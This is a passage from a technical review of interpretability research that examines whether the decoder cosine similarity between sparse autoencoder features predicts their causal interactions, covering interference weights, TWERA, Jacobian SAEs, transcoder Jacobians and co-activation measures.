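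All five inert matches in the retrained SAEs had the same cause. The small model had stored some pairs of features as opposites along one line. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The better SAE learned a single feature for that line. Because its encoder passes only positive scores, this SAE feature was always active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Pushing it in the negative direction still raised the output for feature 8 very selectively, with a specificity of 310, so its decoder direction was the right one for steering feature 8.

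A signed cosine would have flagged these five failures, which depend on ignoring the sign. A connection weight should also flag them, because the encoder's dot product with the opposite direction is negative. It would not flag a feature that gets a positive score but is repeatedly displaced by higher-scoring features, which is the study's suggested explanation for most of the inert pairs in the original poor SAE. Predicting that requires the competing features' scores on the same input.

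The study also checked one public SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. It estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts about the concept and eight others. Seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate the rate of inert matches in real models. The audit as a whole tests whether an SAE recovers single features and never tests two active features together, so it gives only indirect evidence about interactions.

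### Interference weights

Using the encoder direction doesn't remove all the misleading connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show how a model can have sizeable weights between features that have nothing to do with each other. Their simplest model squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weight from feature i to output j is an entry of the matrix U = WᵀW. Because the model's task is to copy every feature to itself, the ideal U would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That ideal matrix has rank 100, but the model maps the features through 20 dimensions, so U has rank at most 20.

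If every feature has a weight of 1 to itself, the squares of all the entries of U must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of that. The remaining 400 is spread over 9,900 entries that should all be zero, so the root mean square error in those entries is at least 0.2. For a dictionary the size of GPT-2 small's, the minimum is about the same as the typical cosine between random directions.

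Olah and colleagues call these unwanted entries interference weights. The model computes with them, but they don't help it and often make its predictions slightly worse. Decoder cosine has the same problem. In this model each feature reads and writes with the same vector, so for directions of length 1 the connection weight equals the decoder cosine.

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference precisely. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal model would have if it didn't need to compress its features. The other removes a weight and counts it as interference if the model's loss, its average prediction error, doesn't increase. When they trained the toy model twice from different starting points, the useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

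A size cutoff can remove interference weights when they are all small. Olah and colleagues built a harder case, in which a model has to learn y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix that connects features only within 8 separate blocks. The model has 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, so no cutoff can separate them cleanly. The two also seemed to overlap in the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Olah and colleagues describe their note as "very preliminary" and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

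### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, computed connection strengths from the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out every connection among tokens, positions, features and output words, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connection weights. The model has no normalisation, so the connection weights reproduce its calculations exactly, apart from the transcoder's error.

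The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this connection has makes the prediction worse. The effect is tiny because other paths almost always outweigh it. A smaller weight, from "IN" to "E", matters much more and helps the model finish "ACETYLCHOLINE".

Turner and colleagues measured how much removing a weight changes the model's output (its effectiveness) and how much removing it raises the loss (its helpfulness). Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights were sometimes the right ones to examine. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text is strongly connected to Chinese characters. But removing weights in order of effectiveness damaged the model far less than removing them in order of size. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the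 loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38.

A connection weight can also be misleading when another path cancels its effect. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive connections come from positions in the text. The attention path supplies almost exactly the opposite input for each position, so the two add up to a nearly constant value. Someone looking only at the weights could wrongly conclude that the feature depends on how far into a document a token is. Other whitespace tokens differ from line breaks in having strong negative connections to the feature, so it needs more input from attention to become active on them.

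Filtering out interference still leaves a complicated diagram. In a random sample of weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, though many did so by very little. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing different features would help more than improving the filter.

In principle, connection weights are still a better measure of influence than decoder cosine. It is not known how much better they are at identifying real interactions, because none of these studies ranks the same pairs by both measures and checks them by ablation. The Pythia triples of Droste and colleagues would be a natural place to make this comparison.

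### Reweighting by co-activation

Two features that are never active on the same token can't influence each other there, however large their connection weight. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, many connections went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. *Circuit Tracing* therefore reweights each connection by how the two features behave on real text. Its measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

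TWERA(i → j) = (E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j]) (w_j · d_i)

where E is an average over all tokens in a dataset. The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, counting each token in proportion to how active the later feature is on it. A simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), replaces the fraction with the earlier feature's activation averaged over the dataset, counting it as zero wherever the later feature is off. ERA gives low scores to all the inputs of a rare feature, and dividing by E[z_j] corrects for that.

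Suppose feature j has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens and is off everywhere else. Feature i has an activation of 4 on 30 of those tokens, and their connection weight is 0.3. The fraction is then (30 × 40)/(100 × 10) = 1.2, and TWERA is 0.36. A third feature that has a connection weight of 0.9 to j but is never active on the same tokens as j has a TWERA of 0.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA values often differ a lot from the raw weights, which makes the method sensitive to the choice of dataset. In the example, if feature i were active on 90 of 100 tokens in another dataset, TWERA would triple to 1.08 without any change to the model. This may be acceptable for describing how a model behaves on ordinary text, since influence itself varies with the text. It is a more serious problem for predicting behaviour on unusual inputs, because TWERA would give a lower rank to a connection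 that rarely matters in the dataset but could matter a great deal elsewhere.

Co-activation also can't remove all interference. If two features respond to the same word for unrelated reasons and their directions happen to overlap, their TWERA will be high even if the connection has no useful function. TWERA is also too low for connections that switch features off. If feature i always silences feature j, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero despite the strong influence. The negative connections from whitespace tokens to the line-break feature are an example. To capture these effects, Turner and colleagues recalculate whether a feature would be active with the connection removed.

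### Testing the filters

Olah and colleagues used their harder toy model to compare raw weight size, expected attribution, target-weighted expected attribution and co-activation frequency. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. A measure can be useful without finding every real weight, because some matter far more than others. When they credited each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, the results looked much more promising than ordinary recall had suggested.

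Arora, Acharya and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger competing methods in *Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026). Their toy model has the same 128 features and 16 dimensions, but they fixed the compressing matrix at random values instead of training it, which reproduced the original patterns more reliably. By design, about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real, so choosing at random would give a precision of just over 1%.

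Two other methods use the model's loss. Expected gradients averages the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, taken at random points between zero and the weight's full value. Matryoshka attribution, introduced in the same paper, learns a score for every weight. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly switches off all but the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

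Both methods clearly outperformed raw weights, ERA, TWERA and co-activation frequency on the tests that Olah and colleagues devised. When Arora and colleagues weighted real connections by their individual effect on the loss, both methods came close to a perfect ranking. They report these results in graphs and give no numbers for the size of the gap.

They also point out that removing weights one at a time ignores interactions between them. To account for these, they kept only the k highest-scoring weights, set all the others to zero together and measured the loss. Matryoshka attribution did best, and keeping only the weights it ranked highest even gave a lower loss than the full model, which fits the idea that some interference weights do harm.

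The comparison favours methods that use the loss, because the loss also defines the right answer. ERA and TWERA need only the weights and a record of activations, so researchers can apply them to large models. Matryoshka attribution had to learn 16,384 scores in the toy model and would have to learn about 604 million for two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small.

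## Jacobian measurements

Connection weights can account for an MLP's computation only if a transcoder replaces the MLP. Researchers can also keep the original MLP and calculate how its output responds to small changes around a particular input. This gives a Jacobian between features, which captures influence through the layer but has to be recomputed for every token.

### Computing an entry

Suppose one SAE describes an MLP's input and another describes its output. In matrix form, the earlier sum over neurons for the influence of input feature i on output feature j is

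w_jᵀ W₂ D W₁ d_i

The MLP's first matrix, W₁, converts the decoder direction d_i into a change at the input of each neuron. D, a diagonal matrix, multiplies each change by the slope of that neuron's activation function. The second matrix, W₂, converts the results into a change in the MLP's output. The dot product of that change with the later feature's encoder direction, w_j, is the Jacobian entry. The text affects only D and which features are active. Farnik and colleagues compute every entry for a token with three matrix multiplications, because W₁ can act on all the active decoder directions at once. Standard software for derivatives would need a separate backward pass through the layer for each active output feature.

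A small example shows how a layer can rotate a direction. Take vectors with two entries and an MLP with two ReLU neurons, no biases and these matrices (a semicolon starts a new row):

W₁ = (1 0; 0 1)

W₂ = (0 −1; 1 0)

The first neuron reads the first coordinate and writes it to the second. The second neuron reads the second coordinate and writes its negative to the first. When both neurons are active, D is the identity matrix and the layer rotates every small change in its input by 90 degrees. The input features have decoder directions A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6). The output features are P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1), and each has the same encoder and decoder direction.

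| Pair | Decoder cosine | Entry, both neurons active | Entry, only the second active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and P | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| B and Q | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

A influences Q more than any other feature, even though their directions are perpendicular. A has no influence on P, although they have the same direction. B lowers P even though the cosine between their directions is 0.8. A different sentence might switch off the first neuron, which would remove two of the three influences without changing any of the cosines.

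Real MLPs have thousands of neurons and needn't act like a rotation. The example shows only that the angle between d_i and d_j doesn't determine the Jacobian entry. How closely the angle and the entry are related in a trained model has to be measured.

### Training SAEs for a sparse Jacobian

Farnik and colleagues wanted each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so that people could follow the computation. Ordinary SAE training doesn't encourage this, because it rewards sparse activations and accurate reconstruction at each point separately. Their Jacobian SAEs are a pair of SAEs, one on an MLP's input x and one on its output y, which they train together on the loss

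MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ji|

The first two terms of the loss are the reconstruction errors. The third is the average absolute value of the Jacobian entries between active features, multiplied by a constant λ. Each SAE keeps the k highest-scoring features, so at most k² entries are nonzero. Penalising absolute values pushes many entries close to zero while allowing a few to stay large.

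They trained these pairs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens and a k of 32. In the largest model, each SAE had 64 features for every dimension. In a timing test on Pythia-70M, a pair took 72 minutes to train, about 9% longer than two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobian. At a λ of about 0.5 in Pythia-410M, the Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more. Values of λ above 1 made reconstruction clearly worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. In an automated test, the features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

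A penalty on size could have shrunk every entry by the same factor, which would reduce the number of entries above any fixed cutoff without concentrating the influence in fewer pairs. Farnik and colleagues checked for this with a series of norms, some of which depend on all the entries and others mainly on the largest. Uniform shrinking would lower all the norms at about the same rate, but most of the change came from small entries shrinking relative to the large ones.

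In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the median pair had an average absolute Jacobian entry of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.399. The input and output features in that strong pair both respond to the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" and "couldn" just before the apostrophe. They appear to have the same meaning, and a decoder-cosine rule aims to find such pairs. However, the paper doesn't give their decoder cosine, and the features describe different vectors, so a shared meaning doesn't guarantee similar directions.

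Farnik and colleagues also trained SAEs on transformers with randomly reset weights. Trained models always had sparser Jacobians than random ones, though the difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs. The penalty produced a larger relative improvement in sparsity in trained models. The sparsity therefore partly reflects what the model has learned.

That last result matters for decoder cosine because most studies that use it work with ordinary SAEs. If an ordinary output feature depends a little on many of the 32 active input features, a rule that selects only its nearest neighbour will miss most of its inputs, even when that neighbour is one of them. Removing any single input might also have too little effect to pass an ablation threshold.

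The entries seem fairly stable for a given pair. In Pythia-410M, the standard deviation of a pair's entry had a median of about 0.00026 across pairs, well below the median of 0.0007 for its average size. A fixed number, such as a cosine, could therefore match a pair's typical entry. But half of the pairs in the sample had six or fewer nonzero entries, perhaps often from similar sentences, so their true variation could be larger. In a small sample from Pythia-70M, the entries had correlations of only about 0.1 with the activations of the two features, so two strongly active features aren't necessarily strongly connected.

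### Whether a derivative predicts an ablation

A derivative predicts the effect of an ablation exactly if the later feature responds linearly as the earlier one falls to zero. Farnik and colleagues tested this by varying one input feature, holding the others fixed and recording one output feature. Of 10,000 sampled curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% stayed at zero up to a threshold, jumped there, and then rose or fell in a straight line. Most of the remaining 2% curved gradually.

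They also subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation, which had a median of 2.5, and compared the change in the output feature with the Jacobian entry. The two matched almost exactly in size for 97.7% of 10 million pairs in Pythia-410M. In a similar test on Pythia-70M, 2.1% of pairs formed a separate cluster, with Jacobian entries near zero but large changes in the output feature. In these pairs, the input feature was close to a threshold. Subtracting 1 pushed the output feature out of the 32 highest scores, so its activation fell to zero.

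The 97.7% figure overstates how well derivatives predict influence, because most entries are tiny. For a pair with almost no connection, the derivative and the actual change are both close to zero, so they agree easily. Suppose that 98% of pairs change by about 0.002, the average entry size in Pythia-410M, and that the other 2% lose 0.5 (an invented figure) when the output feature drops out. Those few pairs then account for more than four fifths of the total change, and the Jacobian predicts almost none of it. A better test would measure the match separately for pairs with large changes, which researchers would call interactions.

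Subtracting 1 is also a smaller change than removing a feature with an activation of 2.5, and a larger change crosses more thresholds. The contraction features illustrate the problem. In the example with the largest entry, the input feature's activation peaks at 19.4 and the output feature's at 6.2. If both peaks occur on the same token, the derivative implies that removing the input feature would lower the output feature's activation by 0.399 × 19.4, or 7.7. The output feature's activation is only 6.2, so it would reach zero before the input feature's did. The Jacobian correctly indicates a strong influence here but overestimates its size.

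The results may also be less favourable for ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues found noticeably more straight-line relationships between features with Jacobian SAEs, so the penalty seems to make these relationships more linear as well as sparser.

The Jacobian is also limited to features that are already active. If an input feature keeps an output feature switched off, the entry is zero, because a tiny change can't bring the output feature into the top 32, even though removing the input feature could. A Jacobian therefore misses the kind of suppression that Turner and colleagues found between whitespace tokens and the line-break feature. The curves and the subtraction test sampled only active features, so they can't show how often this suppression happens.

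Two features can also have a joint effect even when the output changes linearly with each one. Suppose an output feature equals the product of the *bank* and *money* activations, which are 4 and 3. If either activation is held fixed, the output rises in a straight line as the other rises. Removing either feature lowers the output from 12 to 0, and so does removing both, so the joint effect is 12. Measuring it requires changing both features, as the four-run formula does.

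### The Local Interaction Basis

Before Jacobian SAEs, Bushnaq and colleagues tried choosing directions by their Jacobians in 2024 with the Local Interaction Basis. This basis has at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, far fewer than an SAE's dictionary.

The method works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, it finds the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It drops components with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then collects the Jacobians to the next layer over many inputs and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which a small change has the most effect. It drops directions with no effect and scales the others by their importance to the next layer.

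Bushnaq and colleagues compared the result with ordinary principal components. To test how many connections a network needs, they gave each connection a derivative-based score, ablated the lowest-scoring connections first, and measured how many they could remove before performance fell past a set limit. Ablating a connection means calculating one later feature as if the earlier feature were zero, while every other later feature still receives the earlier feature's actual value. The scores are integrated gradients in principle, but the researchers used the derivative only at the features' actual values, which they found to be a good approximation.

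The method worked best on small networks. In five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the new directions always needed fewer connections than principal components. In one classifier, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. The method also found a single direction for telling animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the single direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses it to tell animals from vehicles.

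In five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new directions needed fewer connections across attention in every model, but fewer across the MLP in only three. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components across the five models seemed irrelevant to later computation, compared with 3 of the new directions.

The method did not achieve its aim on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the connections with either set of directions before the loss rose by 0.1, a fairly large increase. The new directions had a slight and inconsistent advantage. The connections that remained across attention and MLP layers were mostly too dense to interpret. Four of the new directions tracked a token's position, but principal components gave very similar results, and the new directions were no easier to interpret overall. In a much smaller model trained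 on children's stories, the new directions had a more consistent advantage in sparsity.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, in which case a basis, which has at most one direction per dimension, cannot separate them all. The success of Jacobian SAEs is consistent with that explanation, though the two studies used different models, baselines and measures of sparsity. Both studies give a reason not to treat decoder directions as fixed facts about a model, because adding a Jacobian term to the objective changes which directions the method finds and therefore the cosines between them.

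### How far to trust a transcoder's Jacobian

If a transcoder's Jacobian matched the MLP's, connection weights between transcoder features would describe the original model's local behaviour well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on public transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

For a given token, the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of d_f e_fᵀ over the active features, where e_f is a feature's encoder direction and d_f its decoder direction. The real MLP's Jacobian has two terms per neuron because Gemma's MLPs are gated. Each neuron computes two linear projections of its input, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other, so a change in the input affects both factors. If two features affect different projections, the neuron can also produce a joint effect like the one in the *bank* and *money* product.

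Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it approximates into vectors and took the cosine between them, which they call Jacobian alignment. It was only about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Even after the best possible rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian therefore accounts for about 9% (0.3²) of the squared norm of the MLP's. A transcoder can evidently reproduce an MLP's output well enough to be useful without responding to small changes in the input the same way.

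Almost all the agreement came from what the paper calls neuron features, whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the MLP. Keeping only these features gave the same alignment of about 0.3, while keeping only the others gave about 0.05. Neuron features made up about 9% of the dictionary in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B but 64% of all activations. They are much rarer in early layers, so a transcoder's Jacobian may match the MLP's less closely there.

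An MLP with thousands of neurons has a more complex Jacobian than any sum over a few dozen active features, so a sparse model can't reach an alignment of 1. But sparsity alone doesn't explain the low score. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only as many of the MLP's most active neurons as the transcoder had active features and set the rest to zero, the alignment in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

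Training may also leave some transcoder directions partly arbitrary. In one transcoder that keeps the 64 highest scores, the encoder directions of features that don't match a neuron still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values. Connection weights computed from these encoders could partly reflect the random start. The problem was smaller in a transcoder with a different selection rule, where most active features had moved a long way during training.

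The measure gives equal weight to every direction of change, including many that rarely occur in real text, so the low alignment doesn't mean that 91% of a transcoder's predictions are wrong. A transcoder could do better on the changes that matter. The study also tests only derivatives, not how well the transcoder predicts the effects of removing features. When a connection passes through a transcoder feature unrelated to any single neuron, researchers should still check the effect in the original model before relying on the weights.

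### The missing comparison with decoder cosine

No published study appears to plot the cosine similarity of decoder directions against Jacobian entries for the same pairs of features. The correlation between them is unknown, and so is how many pairs have perpendicular directions but large Jacobian entries, or similar directions but small entries. The closest work is by Droste and colleagues, who compared cosine similarity with ablation effects along a path with no MLP between the two features.

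The proofs by Suvorikova and colleagues concern two features in the same position, so they don't cover an earlier feature acting on a later one. Their limit on the similarity of two features' estimated effects also applies to Jacobians that vary with the input, if co-activation is weighted by how strongly the Jacobian transmits each feature.

A rough calculation suggests what a direct comparison might find. Let J be the MLP's Jacobian, W₂ D W₁, in a model with n dimensions. Suppose that w_j has length 1 and a cosine of c with d_i, and that the pair's orientation is otherwise random. The average entry is then

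c × tr(J) / n

where tr(J), the trace, is the sum of J's diagonal entries. In the example with two neurons, the rotation has a trace of zero, so over all possible directions cosine would have no average relationship with influence. The trace is also the sum over neurons of slope × (input weights · output weights). If an MLP's neurons mostly strengthen the directions they read, the trace is positive and similar features tend to have positive entries. If its neurons mostly erase what they read, the trace is negative and similar features tend to suppress each other.

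Between two SAEs on the residual stream, the direct path adds the identity matrix to J, and the average entry becomes c × (1 + tr(J)/n). Decoder cosine captures the contribution of the added 1, so its success at matching features across the residual stream doesn't carry over to MLP Jacobians.

Trained directions aren't random, so the trace can't replace measuring actual pairs. A direct test would need little more computation than Farnik and colleagues have already done, since the same SAEs supply both the Jacobian entries and the cosines between decoder directions. The test should use both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, because the Jacobian penalty changes the directions being compared. For a sample of pairs, it should also remove the input features entirely and record which output features switch on or off, because a Jacobian is most likely to miss those influences.

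## Whether similar features are active together

Two features in the same layer can combine only on tokens where both are active, and their decoder directions don't show how often that happens. Most pairs are rarely active together. An SAE with 16,384 features, 40 of them active at a time, has about 134 million possible pairs, and only 780 of these are active on any one token. If all pairs were active together equally often, each would be active on about 6 tokens per million. In practice, some pairs are active together constantly and others never are, and both kinds can have the same cosine similarity.

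### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams call the average reconstruction overlap of two features their effective interference, and write it as

I = ρ π M

Here ρ is the decoder cosine, π is how often the two features are active together, and M is the mean product of their activations when they are. Some invented pairs show how the factors trade off:

| Pair | Cosine ρ | Co-activation π | Mean product M | I |
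|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, never active together | 0.8 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Dissimilar, often active together | 0.1 | 2% | 12 | 0.024 |
| Dissimilar, rarely but strongly active together | 0.1 | 0.1% | 240 | 0.024 |
| Opposed, sometimes active together | −0.3 | 1% | 12 | −0.036 |

The pair with the highest cosine has no overlap. The two pairs with a cosine of 0.1 have the same average overlap, although one interacts weakly on many tokens and the other interacts strongly on only a few.

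Activations are never negative, so the cosine has the same sign as I for any pair that is ever active together. It ranks pairs correctly by the size of I only if π M is the same for every pair. Costa and Tolooshams point out that purely geometric measures of interference implicitly rely on this assumption.

Dividing I by the two features' own typical strengths makes pairs easier to compare:

I / √(E[z_i²] E[z_j²]) = decoder cosine × activation similarity

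The second factor is the activation similarity that limits causal similarity in the work of Suvorikova and colleagues. Because this factor lies between 0 and 1, a low cosine guarantees a low overlap relative to the features' strengths, but the overlap can also be low when the cosine is high.

### Training separates features that meet

Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active per token. They used four common types of SAE, which differ mainly in the rule for which features stay active. The most constrained version of each type used the same directions for the encoder and decoder, kept every direction at length 1 and had no encoder bias. The researchers then relaxed each constraint separately to see its effect.

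Over 200 million tokens of training, the total squared cosine across all pairs rose, so the directions in the dictionary became less perpendicular overall. But the total squared effective interference, which measures the overlap that occurs on real text, fell from an early peak.

The *bank* and *money* features show why. Suppose h is exactly 4 times the *bank* direction plus 3 times the *money* direction, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.25. An encoder that reuses the decoder directions gives *bank* a score of 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.75 and *money* a score of 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4. Both are too high, because each feature also picks up part of what belongs to the other. This is called cross-talk, and it makes the reconstruction too long. For two active features in the constrained SAE, Costa and Tolooshams prove that a small training step of size η changes the cosine by about

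−2 η ρ ‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖²

With scores of 4.75 and 4 and a step size of 0.001, one step lowers the cosine from 0.25 to about 0.235. This decrease occurs only on tokens where both features are active, so it doesn't affect pairs that are never active together. The proof doesn't cover 40 active features or the more elaborate training method the researchers used, but the measured trend was the same. In an SAE of this kind, a high cosine is therefore some evidence that two features are rarely active together.

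### Why a separate encoder cancels cross-talk

Ordinary SAEs have separate encoder directions, which let them keep the overlap in the decoder and remove the cross-talk in the encoder. For two features, the ideal encoder direction is

w_i = (d_i − ρ d_j) / (1 − ρ²)

This direction has a dot product of 1 with d_i and 0 with d_j. For *bank*, subtracting a quarter of *money*'s raw score of 4 from *bank*'s raw score of 4.75 and dividing by 0.9375 gives 4. The same correction gives 3 for *money*. The SAE now reconstructs h perfectly, even though the decoder cosine is still 0.25.

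The formula also implies that when two decoder directions have cosine ρ, each encoder has a cosine of √(1 − ρ²) with its own decoder direction. This is 0.97 when ρ is 0.25 but only 0.6 when ρ is 0.8. This agrees with the finding in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that features with close neighbours have encoders that match their decoders less well. The two encoder directions have a cosine of −ρ with each other, so they tilt apart when the decoder directions are similar.

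A real SAE can't apply the formula exactly, because the ideal encoder depends on which 40 features are active and the SAE uses the same encoder for every token. Training should reduce cross-talk most between features that are often and strongly active together, since that cross-talk causes the most error. Consistent with this, in SAEs with separate encoders, pairs with a large π M tended to have positive decoder cosines, while the dot products between one feature's encoder and the other's decoder stayed near zero.

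Less flexible SAEs correct cross-talk less precisely. An SAE that can learn only a constant bias has to subtract the average cross-talk. If *money* has an activation of 3 on half of *bank*'s tokens and is off on the rest, the best constant for *bank* is −0.375. That correction is too small when *money* is active and too large when it is off. The SAEs learned biases close to the values predicted this way, with an average gap of 0.04 to 0.14 depending on the type of SAE.

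The near-zero dot products also matter for downstream influence. Suppose an SAE at the next layer learns near copies of *bank* and *money*. The later *money* feature's encoder then responds little to what the earlier *bank* feature wrote, so the connection weight is close to zero although the decoder cosine is 0.25. Cosine would therefore be most misleading for pairs that often occur together, where an influence would seem most plausible. This is a prediction, because Costa and Tolooshams measured dot products only within one layer.

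### How much of the reconstruction is overlap

Costa and Tolooshams call the average squared length of an SAE's output its energy. It is the sum of each feature's own contribution and the overlap between each pair of features. With separate encoders, the overlaps added up to roughly 40–50% of the energy ignoring their signs, and about 15–25% with signs included, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancelled. For example, overlaps of +32% and −13% add up to 45% ignoring signs and 19% with signs included.

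A total overlap of 40–50% doesn't by itself show that similar features tend to be active on the same tokens. Forty vectors of equal length in random directions in 768 dimensions would have overlaps that add up, ignoring signs, to about 112% of the energy. Unequal activations lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. The net overlap is better evidence, since random directions would give a net close to zero.

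Even so, small cosines can produce the net overlap. If 40 active features have equal activations, an average cosine of 0.0064 produces a net overlap of 20%. Much of the overlap could therefore come from pairs with cosines far below the thresholds of 0.4 or 0.7 that researchers use to look for interactions. Costa and Tolooshams don't report how much of it comes from pairs with high cosines.

The pattern also appeared in public SAEs that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs generally had more overlap than the study's own. The training curves average runs from three random starting points, but the other main results come from a single training run for each setting.

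Costa and Tolooshams state that effective interference describes how an SAE divides its reconstruction among features. It doesn't measure causal relevance or any effect on the model's behaviour, and a positive overlap doesn't necessarily improve the reconstruction.

Some of the positive cosines may also come from the SAE rather than the model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that the wrong number of active features made the SAEs mix correlated features. If an SAE has too few active features to represent both *bank* and *money*, it can reduce its reconstruction error by tilting the *bank* direction towards *money*. The two directions then have a high cosine because the features are often active together. In these tests, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was lowest when the SAE had the right number of active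 features.

Nobody knows how many features an SAE should allow to be active at once for a language model. When Costa and Tolooshams allowed more in one type of SAE, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions generally fell. We would expect this if the sparser SAEs had been mixing features, but Costa and Tolooshams didn't test that explanation.

### Similar features in two dictionaries

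Decoder cosine seems to predict activation similarity much better in a comparison between dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares two SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity (R² = 0.87).

Many of these pairs, such as the two "with" features (cosine 0.99), are the same feature learned twice. The researchers confirmed the duplication by copying single features from the larger SAE into the smaller one. Features whose best match had a cosine below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while features with a closer match tended to make it worse, because a near copy adds nearly the same vector twice. If both "with" features have an activation of 5, for example, they add a vector of length almost 10 where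 one of length 5 was needed.

That doubling is nearly the maximum possible reconstruction overlap. It does no harm when the features are in separate SAEs, because their outputs are never added together, and training doesn't push them apart. In a single SAE, the same pair would waste a feature and distort the reconstruction on every "with" token. Training a single SAE therefore discourages the kind of pair that makes the R² so high.

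The R² also describes only features that have a close match. In the larger GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. On tokens where the "make sure" feature was active, mean squared error was higher by 0.589 for the smaller SAE and 0.293 for the larger one, which suggests that the smaller SAE had no good substitute for the feature. Matches can be even rarer in wide dictionaries. Costa and Tolooshams compared SAEs of 16,384 features that differed in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The share of features that had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 ranged from 16% to 61%, depending on the type of SAE.

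The relationship may also be weaker between SAEs of very different sizes, because a broad feature in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a large SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a base64 feature that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Suppose the three new features have pairwise cosines of 0.8, the original lies midway between them, and each is active on a different third of the original's tokens, at the same strength as the original. Each then has a decoder cosine of 0.93 with the original but an activation similarity of only 0.58. An SAE with 1,536 features is only twice as wide as one with 768, so few such splits are likely between them. The paper reports no R² for wider pairs. It also uses a lower threshold of 0.4 for a match between two Gemma SAEs, so the same cosine can count as a match for one pair of SAEs but not for another.

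### Similar features in one dictionary

The three narrow base64 features have a cosine of 0.8 with one another and are never active together. Each covers cases that the others don't. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives another example of how similar features can be alternatives to one another. A small SAE might represent coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates *blue* and *square*. A larger SAE can represent the blue square with a single *blue square* feature, which is sparser.

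If colours and shapes have perpendicular directions of equal strength, the cosine is a misleading guide to which features are active together in both SAEs. The small SAE's *blue* and *square* features have a cosine of 0, but both are active on every blue square. The large SAE's *blue square* and *blue circle* features have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain *blue*, but they are never active for the same shape.

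Some encoders make it easier for a dictionary to contain closely aligned features, as long as those features aren't active on the same input. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Once the encoder has subtracted the contribution of *blue square*, little remains in that direction for *blue circle* to match.

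Some similar features in one dictionary are alternatives, such as those for "the" and for possessives, which are active in different cases. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found such separation in only about a fifth of closely aligned pairs. The results with separate encoders also show that features that are often active together can have positive cosines. A high cosine within one dictionary could therefore mean that two features are active in different cases, occur together, or contain some of the same mixed-in material. Counting how often they are active together distinguishes the first possibility from the other two.

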